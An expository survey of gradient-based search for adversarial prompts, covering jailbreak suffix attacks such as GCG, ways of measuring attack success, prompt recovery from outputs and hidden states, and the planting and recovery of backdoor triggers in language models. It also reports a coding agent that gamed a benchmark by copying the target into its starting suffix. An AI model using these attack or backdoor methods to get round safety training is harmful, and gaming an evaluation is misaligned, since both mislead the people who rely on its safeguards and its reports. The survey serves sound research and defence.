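# Gradient-Based Search for Adversarial Prompts: Whether It Finds the Inputs That Exist, and What Limits It

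## The search for an adversarial prompt and the size of the space

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019 that researchers still use for experiments of this kind, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Many later models have 100,000 or more.

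The model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Every later step is arithmetic on vectors, so one can use calculus to compute how the output would change if an embedding moved slightly in some direction. But a prompt must be made of actual tokens, and there is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Most of the difficulty in gradient-based prompt search comes from this restriction.

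Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. An adversarial prompt is an input that someone has optimised to get the refused output anyway, and in its most studied form the attacker leaves the request as it is and adds a short, usually meaningless run of tokens, an adversarial suffix. An attacker who has the model's weights can run it at will and compute gradients through it, which makes the attack a white-box attack. Few real attackers are in that position with a commercial model. Researchers assume it because they want to know how the model behaves at its worst, which is the stated purpose of Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*

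### The problem and its score

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software framework that gathers more than fifteen search methods under one interface, give the problem its general form: from a set of permitted token sequences, choose the one that minimises a loss when it sits at a given place in the input. For an adversarial suffix the permitted set is usually every sequence of L tokens from the vocabulary V. The loss is usually the token-forcing loss. The attacker picks a target text y₁, …, yₘ, typically the opening words of a compliant answer, and computes, for a full prompt x that includes the suffix,

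loss(x) = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)].

If the model gives three target tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole target has probability 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. A loss of zero means the target is certain.

The target, a short fixed opening to the reply, stands in for the harmful behaviour. Carlini and colleagues explain that attackers use it because scoring a whole harmful reply would mean generating it token by token and tracing gradients back through every step, whereas scoring a fixed opening takes a single pass through the model. They also found that a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue it. Search methods differ in how they use the loss. Some use gradients to choose which tokens to swap, including Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the 2023 method that most later work uses as a baseline. Others optimise free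 vectors and convert them to tokens, and a third group only queries the loss, without gradients.

Papers report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the search finds an input that produces the wanted behaviour. This rate depends heavily on what counts as the behaviour and how many tries each case gets. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG against Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, on 50 harmful requests. The success rate was 34% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 18% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the replies were, and 4% when a trained classifier scored them. They also sent the plain requests with no attack. The language-model judge found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies per request it found at least one for half of the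 requests. Some of those replies were incoherent, and taking the best of 100 also gives the judge more chances to count a failure as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a reported success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on the goals, the conditions and the definition of success. Two rates are comparable only where those match closely enough for the comparison to bear on the claim being made.

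### Size, density and structure

With GPT-2's vocabulary there are 50,257² sequences of two tokens, about 2.5 billion. That is within reach of brute force. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each of 24 pairings of a small model with a kind of input. Three tokens already give 1.3 × 10¹⁴ sequences, some 30,000 runs of that size. Twenty tokens, a common suffix length, give about 10⁹⁴. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, consider a vocabulary of 100,000 and 25 free positions, which makes 10¹²⁵ sequences, or about 2⁴¹⁵. (Their paper prints 2⁴⁵⁰, a slip in the conversion.)

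The size of the space does not by itself make the search hopeless without a very good guide. If a fraction p of sequences succeed, the chance that K independent random draws include at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For one success in a million (p = 10⁻⁶) and K = 1,000,000, that is about 63%. The formula does not include the length of the sequence. At twenty tokens there would be 10⁸⁸ successful sequences, of which the searcher needs to find only one. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) uses an attack of this kind as a baseline. At each iteration, the attack replaces every token of the suffix with a random one, and it stops when the model gives a wrong answer.

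The success of random search therefore depends on density, the fraction of sequences that work. Wu and Hilton measured it for small transformers with one to four layers, counting an input as a success if it made a chosen token the most probable next one. They picked target tokens with densities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method 65,536 model calls. That many random draws have about a 1 in 2 chance of finding at least one success at a density of 10⁻⁵, and about a 1 in 15,000 chance at 10⁻⁹. These figures do not transfer to arbitrary token strings, because the inputs came from restricted distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. The targets were also single tokens. Lengthening a target can only lower the density or leave it unchanged, because a prompt must produce the added tokens as well as the original ones.

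Search can be easy even when the density is very low. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study how to recover a prompt from its hidden states, the vectors that a model computes while reading it. They prove that, for almost all settings of a model's weights, no two prompts yield the same hidden states. Exactly one sequence is therefore correct, and for twenty GPT-2 tokens the density is 10⁻⁹⁴, the lowest it can be without being zero. Yet recovery takes little computation, because the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. One can try tokens in the first position until the first state matches, keep the matching token, and move on to the next position. If the vocabulary is a, b, c and the prompt is "a b", it takes at most three trials to find the "a" and three more to find the "b". Twenty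 GPT-2 tokens take at most 20 × 50,257 trials, about a million.

The trick works because each correct token can be confirmed separately. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same task on GPT-2, accordingly treats the difficulty as one of computing the answer efficiently, since a unique answer is known to exist. The search for an adversarial suffix has far less information to go on, because the loss is one number for the whole sequence, and whether a token in position 3 helps may depend on the token in position 17. How much useful structure the loss still has is an empirical question, and most research on gradient search is in effect an attempt to answer it.

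### What theory proves about the hard cases and the easy ones

Theory has an answer at the pessimistic end. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a transformer has a prompt of limited length that brings the loss on a given target below a given value. This holds even for a single query with a single answer. NP-complete means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but that a method which always found solutions quickly would do the same for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to have no fast method. (That belief, P ≠ NP, is still unproved.)

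The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause gives three conditions and holds if at least one is met. For any such list, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer whose vocabulary has one token per variable and one per clause. A variable counts as true if its token appears often enough in the prompt. The transformer gives the next clause token a high probability only if the prompt's choices satisfy that clause. The target text is the sequence of clause tokens, so any prompt that makes the transformer produce it gives a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

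So no method finds successful prompts quickly for every transformer and every target, unless P = NP. This result describes how effort grows over an infinite family of problems, and the proof constructs the hard ones by hand. It implies nothing about one trained model with a 20-token suffix, just as the NP-completeness of 3-SAT does not stop engineers from solving large instances every day. Yu and colleagues also note that their result on optimisation covers globally optimal prompts, not the local optima that gradient methods reach in practice. An attacker can usually make do with a good enough suffix. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, conclude that worst-case hardness gives no meaningful guarantee of safety, since an attacker needs to succeed only on some instances. They seem right, but the fact that the hard cases are artificial does not show that successful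 prompts are easy to find for trained models.

An older result about text classifiers is among the most optimistic. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who may replace up to m words of a document to raise a classifier's score for a wrong label. This problem is also NP-hard in general. But suppose the score is submodular, meaning that allowing one more word to be replaced never adds more to the score after other words have been made replaceable than it would have before. If the attacker then greedily picks whichever word adds most, each step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap to the best achievable score. After m steps at most 1/e of the gap remains, so greedy replacement achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain.

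Lei and colleagues prove diminishing returns for two kinds of network. One is a simplified convolutional network, which scans the text in windows of a few words. The windows may not overlap, the output weights may not be negative, there is no final softmax layer, and the proof considers only replacements that raise the network's internal scores. The other is a recurrent network, which reads word by word, with a memory of a single number, positive weights and an activation function that flattens as it rises. Neither is close to a transformer, and a language model could violate the diminishing-returns condition. Wu and Hilton describe a model that favours the target only when the last two input tokens are identical. Changing either token alone may then gain nothing even when changing both would work, so a search that accepts one improvement at a time may never make the first change. Even where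 the guarantee holds, 63% of the best gain in score may not be enough to flip the label.

### Three ways to fail

A search can end without the wanted behaviour for three reasons. The permitted set may contain no successful sequence, the search may have missed one that exists, or it may have found a sequence with a low loss that did not produce the behaviour. Carlini and colleagues' distinction between robust models and weak attacks covers the first two. The third arises because the search uses a target text as a stand-in for the behaviour.

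It is hard to say in general whether a successful sequence exists. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that transformers of the common design can almost always be made to produce any output vector by some choice of input embeddings. The theorem assumes direct control of the embeddings, and they say it does not carry over to attacks that must use real tokens. For tokens, a counting argument from Yu and colleagues limits which targets can be reached. A prompt can give a probability of one half or more to at most two different answers. There are 50,257 times as many 21-token texts in GPT-2's vocabulary as there are 20-token suffixes, so at most about one such text in 25,000 has a suffix that makes it that likely. Nearly all of the unreachable texts are gibberish that no attacker wants, and the argument does not settle whether any particular sensible target is reachable. It does show that a solution may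 not exist, though any such claim applies only to a particular length, position and target.

The mismatch between loss and behaviour is easier to observe. In a few of Carlini and colleagues' trials, the chat model Vicuna produced the target toxic phrase, then withdrew it as a joke in the same reply. Their automatic check tested only for the phrase, so it counted these replies as successes. A stricter judge would have counted them as failures, however much the search was improved.

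Any of the three reasons can produce the same low success rate. A rate of 10% could mean that one request in ten has a working suffix and the search finds every one. It could also mean that every request has a working suffix and the search finds a tenth of them, or that the search always reaches a low loss but only one reply in ten goes on to be harmful. The model is resistant to the attacks in the permitted set only in the first case. In the second, a better search method will raise the rate without any change to the model, and in the third, a better choice of target may do so.

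GCG missed successful inputs when it was tested against SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it processes. In the SecAlign designers' own evaluation, GCG succeeded close to 0% of the time. Pandya and colleagues attacked the same defended models with a different loss, which favours prompts that make the model attend to the attacker's instruction, and succeeded 75% of the time on the version built on Mistral and 57% on the one built on Llama 3. The two searches did not cover quite the same space, because Pandya and colleagues allowed 25 tokens, placed before or after the instruction, while the original evaluation allowed 20 after it. The tighter limit may explain part of GCG's near-zero success rate.

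## Tests in which a successful prompt is known to exist

It took a stronger attack, built by Pandya and colleagues, to show that GCG's near-zero score against SecAlign was due to a weakness of the search. A known-solution test can reveal such a weakness without a stronger attack. The researcher first makes sure that at least one successful input exists and then runs the search, so any failure is a failure of the search.

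### The 2023 test cases

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues applied such tests to language models, following a framework that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed in 2022 for adversarial attacks in general. They wanted to know why two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, did so badly against chat models. ARCA uses gradients to replace tokens one position at a time, while GBDA runs gradient descent on probabilities over tokens. Each attack could insert 30 tokens and succeeded if the model then produced a chosen toxic phrase. With the tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on Meta's LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid harmful output. GBDA's success rates on the same models were 16%, 10% and 1%.

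These numbers are weak evidence that the fine-tuning made Vicuna robust, because ARCA could fail just as badly on LLaMA, which had no such protection. When the tokens came before the question, it succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA and 6% on Vicuna.

Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2 to separate the two explanations. They took a piece of text from Wikipedia, put each of a million random token sequences in front of it, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. The continuation hardly ever changes for some texts. "Barack" leads to "Obama" almost regardless of what comes before it, but "The first name [Barack" probably leads to a closing bracket. They kept texts with few different continuations and made the rarest one the target, fixing its frequency at one in a million. The attack then had to find tokens to put in front of the text that would make GPT-2 produce the target. The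 eight sets of cases differed in the length of the target and in how many tokens the attacker controlled (2, 5, 10 or 20).

On average over the eight sets, ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. Both did somewhat better when allowed more tokens. With twice as many tokens as the original case allowed, ARCA solved 14.6% and GBDA 6.2%, and with ten times as many they solved 30.6% and 9.5%.

Carlini and colleagues list a 100% pass rate for brute force, which follows from using brute force to produce the cases. A fresh run of a million random draws would solve about 63% of cases with a true frequency of one in a million. It might solve fewer, since picking the rarest continuation favours ones that turned up by luck. That is still far above ARCA's rate. The solutions were therefore within practical reach, but this does not show that random sampling is more efficient, because the pass rates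 come without a matched count of model calls.

The pass rates also can't be used to estimate the share of jailbreaks that the attacks missed, because the test cases are harder by design. ARCA got toxic phrases out of this same GPT-2 84% of the time. The pass rates do show that ARCA often misses solutions that blind sampling can find, so its 8% on Vicuna is not proof of robustness.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that an improved text attack would get harmful output from aligned models. Their second reason was that, by altering an image, they could get toxic text from every model they tried that accepts both images and text. Zou and colleagues published GCG about a month later. *Faster-GCG* (2024), which refines the method, credits GCG with making jailbreaks by token search practical. GCG's success bore out the conjecture, although Nguyen and colleagues' results on Llama 2 show that the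 search is far from always successful.

Carlini and colleagues also asked that future attacks not be treated as reliable until they pass these test cases. Nobody appears to have published results on those cases for GCG or any later method, so it is unknown how many GCG would solve. Its success at jailbreaking is a poor basis for a guess, because an attack can break many aligned models and still miss most of the rare solutions in the tests.

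### Forcing ten random tokens

*Claudini* (2026) includes a modern counterpart. AI coding agents wrote and tested new search algorithms, starting from a library of 33 published ones. The target was ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the prompt consisted only of a 15-token suffix. Because the targets were random, a method could not benefit from phrases the model is already likely to write. Every method had the same limit of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per attack.

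The researchers regard the task as solvable because an instruction to repeat the target should work, and the suffix has room for the ten target tokens and five more for the instruction's wording. Better evidence came from an agent running GPT-5.5, which found within eight attempts that it could copy the target into the starting suffix. From that start, the search reached an average loss of 0.04 on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers called this a valid but unintended shortcut, told the agent to stop using it and left it out of their main comparison. The result is still very useful for judging the other methods because it shows how low the loss can go.

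| Search on Qwen-2.5-7B | Test loss | Probability per target token | Probability of all ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest published method | 4.02 | 1.8% | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Same method after automatic tuning | 2.45 | 8.6% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Agent-designed method | 0.26 | 77% | 7% |
| Start that contains the target | 0.04 | 96% | 67% |

The conversion to probabilities treats each loss as an average per target token. The formula in *Claudini* sums over the ten tokens, but the pseudocode takes an average, and only an average fits the weakest methods' scores of 12 to 18. If those scores were sums, even the weakest methods would have given each random token a probability of 16% to 30%. As averages, they are plausible for failed attempts, since a model that spread its probability evenly over Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.9 per token. A loss of 4 therefore means a typical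 probability of about 1.8% for each target token and practically no chance of producing the whole target. The reported losses are also averaged over many targets, so the agent-designed method does much better than 7% on some targets and much worse on others.

All four rows used the same model, suffix length and budget. The strongest published method ended with a loss a hundred times as high as one that a 15-token suffix can reach, and the difference is due to the search. Settings explain part of the difference, since automatic tuning with 100 trials per method lowered the loss from 4.02 to 2.45. The agent-designed method, by Claude Opus 4.6, mostly recombined and retuned parts of published methods.

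The ranking of methods depends on the model. On Qwen-2.5-7B, plain GCG had a loss of 7.62 and ARCA had a loss of 12.26, which is no better than giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, ARCA did slightly better than GCG, at 1.28 against 1.78. On Llama-2-7B, the best agent-designed method in the comparison reached 3.97, worse than the best published method at 3.41 and a tuned version of GCG at 3.05. The result for the copied target covers only Qwen, so it is uncertain how much of the remaining loss on Llama 2 a better search could remove.

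### Recovering a prompt from the output

An easy way to create a task with a known solution is to feed a prompt to a model, keep the output and have the search recover the prompt. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) ran GCG, ARCA and several other methods on a task of this kind, the closest thing to a rerun of the 2023 tests. They fed random sequences of one to ten tokens to TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and recorded the scores that determine the probability of every possible next token. The loss is the distance between the recorded probabilities and those that a candidate input produces. The original input has a loss of zero, and no other input did in their tests, so it is in effect the only solution.

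GCG recovered 11.8% of the inputs exactly, ARCA 10.1%, and PEZ, which optimises free vectors but computes its gradients at the nearest real tokens, 14.1%. The set contains equally many inputs of each length, so a method that recovered every one-token input and nothing longer would score 10%. GCG put 29.1% of the tokens in the right place, which suggests that it often recovered only part of an input. Skapars and colleagues' method, SODA, which runs gradient descent on a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and resets periodically, recovered 79.5%. They set the number of iterations for GCG and ARCA so that the worst-case computing time was similar to SODA's. The details of the search matter, since SODA's success rate fell to 44.2% when Skapars and colleagues switched off the resets.

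SODA recovered 98.5% of the five-token inputs and 13.6% of the ten-token ones, even though only one ten-token sequence in 10⁴⁷ is correct. ARCA solved 11.1% of Carlini and colleagues' cases, in which about one sequence in a million was correct. The methods and models differ, but SODA's loss also contained more information. SODA could compare about 50,000 numbers for every candidate, whereas a search that forces a chosen token uses only that token's probability. Skapars and colleagues measured the effect of this extra information on inputs of up to three tokens, with 1,000 iterations each. SODA recovered 99.9% of the inputs from the full set of scores for one output token, 34.7% from the ten highest scores and 0.7% from the identity of the output token alone. The last figure makes forcing a token look harder than it is, because many inputs lead to the same next token, and a method that finds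 a different one has forced the token without recovering the original input.

A looser task accepts any prompt that makes the model respond as it does to the original. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) uses GCG to look for such prompts and measures their KL divergence from the original. The divergence is zero when two prompts lead to exactly the same output probabilities, so the original itself has a divergence of zero, but for some examples GCG failed to find any prompt with a low divergence.

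A search can also fail to recover a prompt for reasons other than the search method. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) took 100 prompts written for the image generator Stable Diffusion, made ten images from each and used several methods, including GCG, PEZ and random search, to look for a prompt to fit each image. Optimising through the image generator would have taken too much computation, so they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The resulting prompts were not very similar to the originals. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the prompts from PEZ scored 0.35, while a captioning model, which does no search, scored 0.40.

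Yet every search method achieved a better CLIP score than the original prompts did. The searches had succeeded by that measure, and the poor recovery came from using CLIP's score as a stand-in for the prompt behind the image. A planted solution tests the search only if it is also a good solution by the loss the search minimises. Unlike the original image prompts, the original input in Skapars and colleagues' task meets that condition.

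### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

Recovering a prompt from hidden states has a unique solution, and the loss can confirm each token separately, so the task tests whether a gradient method uses that structure. Nikolaou and colleagues compared three methods on 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens each. PEZ, a gradient method that optimises all positions together, recovered none of them, after an average of 6,133 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order, one position at a time, recovered every prompt, taking 3,890 seconds on average. Their own method, SipIt, also works one position at a time but uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered every prompt in 28 seconds, about 140 times faster than trying tokens in random order.

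The method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* also works through the positions of a GPT-2 prompt in order. At each one it runs gradient descent on a free vector and then tests the real tokens nearest to the result. Its success rate depends heavily on the budget, so a test with a small budget can greatly understate what the method can do. With up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, it exactly recovered about 14% of ten-token prompts with 250 gradient steps and 84% with 2,000 steps. In the paper's main comparison, the rate rose from 66.9% with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates to 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The paper attributes this improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but by its own figures the extra steps account for a good part of it. Because 10,000 candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, the method relies partly on brute force at that setting.

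### How far the results carry over

Most of these tests use small models, artificial targets or both. Model size seems to matter less than one might expect. Skapars and colleagues recovered 29.4% of seven-token inputs from the smallest GPT-2 and 32.9% from GPT-2 XL, which is about 18 times as large. For two Qwen models, whose vocabulary is three times the size of GPT-2's, the rates were 11.1% for the smaller model and 2.9% for the larger. The largest model they tested has 3 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the much larger models that companies deploy.

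Random text is probably harder than the text that attackers care about. SODA recovered 79.5% of random inputs to TinyStories-33M, 87.6% of inputs from Reddit comments and 95.7% of inputs from children's stories like those the model was trained on. An attacker who wants a chat model to begin its answer in an ordinary compliant way may therefore have an easier task than these tests suggest. But developers train chat models to avoid that answer, and no comparable training makes a random target harder to reach.

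There is some direct evidence that results on random targets carry over to real attacks. *Claudini* took methods that agents had developed on random targets and used them for prompt injection against a 70-billion-parameter model trained with a SecAlign defence. The best methods succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the strongest published method after tuning. The method that copies the target into the starting point scored below 82%, despite its loss of 0.04 on random targets, presumably because its advantage came from the starting point and not from the search.

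Even when a solution is known to exist, there may be no practical way to find it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be infeasible to reverse. Anyone can hash a text to create a target with a known solution, but no practical search will find an input that produces that target. Carlini and colleagues write that any failure on their tests indicates a flawed attack. That is fair for their tests, where a million samples were enough to find a solution, but the existence of a solution would not be enough to justify the claim.

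Tests with known solutions can also help estimate how likely it is that an input exists when a search fails to find one. Skapars and colleagues apply this to checking whether a disputed output could have come from a given model. SODA finds 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 iterations, so they conclude that if it finds nothing, one can be 90% confident that no four-token input produces the output. This is about right if the input was as likely to exist as not before the search, since a failed search then lowers the chance that it exists from 50% to 9%. But someone who was 99% sure that an input existed should still be 91% sure after the search fails. A high starting probability is more realistic for chat models, because attackers have repeatedly found working suffixes for them, and few attacks on these models have been measured to find anywhere near 90% of the inputs that exist.

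## Planted triggers and backdoors that search cannot reach

The tests so far used models that nobody had tampered with. Someone who controls part of a model's training can also plant a successful input. The behaviour the attacker ties to this secret input is called a backdoor, and the input is its trigger. In a common research example, the model answers normally unless the prompt contains a certain string, which makes it repeat one hostile sentence over and over.

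A defender who knows that a model has a backdoor knows that a successful input exists, as in a known-solution test. But the defender often wants the trigger itself, because it shows what the attacker planned and which inputs to block. The token-forcing loss doesn't reliably distinguish the trigger from other inputs, because an input that forces the target by accident can score as well as the planted one. If a million suffixes force a target and an attacker planted ten of them, a search that always succeeds and is equally likely to end on any of the million will return a planted one on average once in 100,000 runs.

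### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS 2023, scored entrants on both tasks. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model, to output each of 100 target texts in response to any of ten triggers. Entrants received the model's weights, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of those targets. They had to supply triggers for the other 80, using at most two days of computing on an A100 GPU.

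*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on the smaller of the two competition models, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The forcing score measures how closely the model's output matches the target. The recall score is the similarity between each planted trigger and the closest submitted guess, averaged over the triggers. Both scores use BLEU, a measure of shared runs of words that equals 1 for identical texts.

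| Method | Forcing score | Recall score |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, original code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | not given | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The winning team got the model to produce nearly every target text. The original GCG code mostly failed, although every target had at least ten solutions. Late in the competition, one team discovered that a search for one target converged much faster if it started from a trigger planted for another, even when the texts were unrelated.

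The winners scored only 0.167 on recall. A guess earns partial credit for sharing a few words with a trigger, so this score does not mean that they found one trigger in six. Random sentences that resembled the known triggers scored about as well, without any use of the model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes a participant's later account, reports that most of the recovered inputs did not match the planted ones. It also offers an untested conjecture that the gap between forcing and recall widens in larger models.

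Maloyan and colleagues tried several other losses meant to single out the planted triggers, and none did. In the practice models, the triggers were not local minima of these losses, and the search easily found inputs that scored better. The organisers tried to fix this in the final models, where the triggers were local minima more often, but not consistently. When other inputs score better on the loss than the trigger does, a better optimiser will not help find the trigger and may well lead away from it. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, therefore add a separate verification step, which uses rephrased prompts and small perturbations to tell triggers from other strings that act like them.

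### The 2024 competition on universal backdoors

Entrants in a competition at the 2024 SaTML conference came much closer to the planted triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned a quarter of the training data. The poisoned examples rewarded harmful answers to requests that ended with a secret string, which was different for each model. Adding that string to almost any request then made the model comply. Entrants had to find a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens for each model, and a separate reward model scored how safe the resulting answers were.

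The average safety score, summed over the five models, was 12.0 with no suffix and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winning team, TML, lowered it to −33.4, which was 91% of the drop the planted triggers produced. The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, reached −29.7 (84%), and the third team reached −20.4 (65%). Mitka recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

The two leading entrants used information that a single model does not provide. All five models started from the same base model, and a trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned training data, so both entrants assumed that the embeddings of those tokens would have moved further than others. For each pair of models, TML listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most, and then, for each model, kept the tokens that appeared in all of its lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates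 out of 32,001 for four of the models, and 480 for the fifth. For those four models, the number of possible five-token suffixes fell from 3.4 × 10²² to between 4 × 10⁷ and 9 × 10⁸, few enough for random search to work well. Mitka also guessed missing pieces of English words, after the organisers hinted that some triggers were readable. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender will seldom have several models built from the same base model but poisoned differently.

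TML also used gradients on two models that tended to refuse in the same words, picking out tokens likely to make that refusal less probable. On one of these models, the search found a suffix that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger did (−7.1 against −5.2) and shared no token with it. As in the 2023 result, the search found an input that worked very well but did not help identify the trigger.

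### Trigger recovery in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent results rely far more on traces that poisoning leaves in a model than on searching over tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, consider a search over the whole vocabulary infeasible for many modern models. Their scanner uses no gradients and exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates text with 510 sampling settings. The output often includes whole training examples containing the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur, ranks pieces of them by their effect on the model's attention and output probabilities, and runs the model on the ten best.

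Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the method on 41 models that print a fixed sentence when the trigger is present, and it found a working input for 36. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code in response to a trigger, one of them using a string that did not resemble the planted trigger.

Inputs other than the exact trigger often activate a backdoor. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though partial triggers were less effective in another model family. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different trigger words also drew harmful replies from backdoored versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. This makes a backdoor easier to detect but its exact trigger harder to identify, because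 other inputs produce the same behaviour.

Comparing weights can still help find a trigger when there is a reference to compare them with. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how unusual the change to each token is relative to clean fine-tuning. On four models with 355 to 494 million parameters, the top-ranked alphabetic token belonged to the trigger in all 15 runs. This identifies only one token, sometimes just a fragment of a word, and the full method has not been run on larger models. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a cruder version ranked a trigger token between 370th and 666th. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) recovers the general subject of a trigger. For a model whose trigger contains the word "deployment", the method's top group of prompts was about being deployed, but none of those prompts set off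 the backdoor.

In a 2026 contest, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in a small warm-up model and in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. About 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model, but nobody fully solved the other two, as tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how one contestant found the first large model's trigger by comparing its weights with those of the public DeepSeek-V3. Given the tokens that stood out, another language model suggested the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid, and the trigger turned out to be a starting grid. The same contestant could not get greedy search to work. Few entrants could afford to run models this large themselves, so someone with a bigger budget may be able to find the two unsolved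 backdoors.

Triggers defined by meaning, such as any mention of a future year, need still other methods. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known backdoored behaviour and searched inside the model for the concept that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

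### Why a password check gives the gradient nothing to follow

All these backdoors came from training on examples. An attacker who writes part of the network by hand can make the trigger far harder to find. The simplest case is a password check. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes one from an earlier puzzle, a hand-built network that outputs 0 for almost every text. The network computes the input's MD5 hash, a 16-byte code of the same kind as SHA-256, and compares it with a stored hash.

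The comparison uses ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. For a computed byte v and a stored byte x, the network calculates

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

If v equals x, this is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is three too high, it is 2 − 6 + 4 = 0, and if v is too low, every term is zero. The network adds the results for the 16 bytes, subtracts 15 and applies ReLU once more. If ten bytes match, the sum is 10 − 15 = −5 and the output is 0. A slight change to the input leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is exactly zero and ranks all replacements equally.

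An attacker could remove the final steps and minimise the distance between the computed hash and the stored one. The gradient would then no longer vanish everywhere, but it would still be useless because similar texts have unrelated hashes. A text whose hash matches ten bytes of the stored hash is no closer to the password than one whose hash matches none.

The person whose attempt Jane Street recounts tried an integer-programming solver and then a SAT solver, a program for problems like 3-SAT, but neither succeeded. He eventually recognised the hash function from the network's repeating structure. The stored hash was readable in the weights, so he could search for the password by hashing pairs of English words. A list of 10,000 words, which gives 100 million pairs, was too short, but a longer one worked. If the password had been 16 random bytes, there would have been 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities,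 and no word list would have helped.

### Backdoors with a cryptographic guarantee

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this idea for classifiers. They use digital signatures, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, no efficient method can produce a valid signature for a new message, even given many signed ones.

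The attacker can add a signature checker to any classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier behaves exactly as before. To use the backdoor, the attacker replaces the signature part of an input with a valid signature of the message part.

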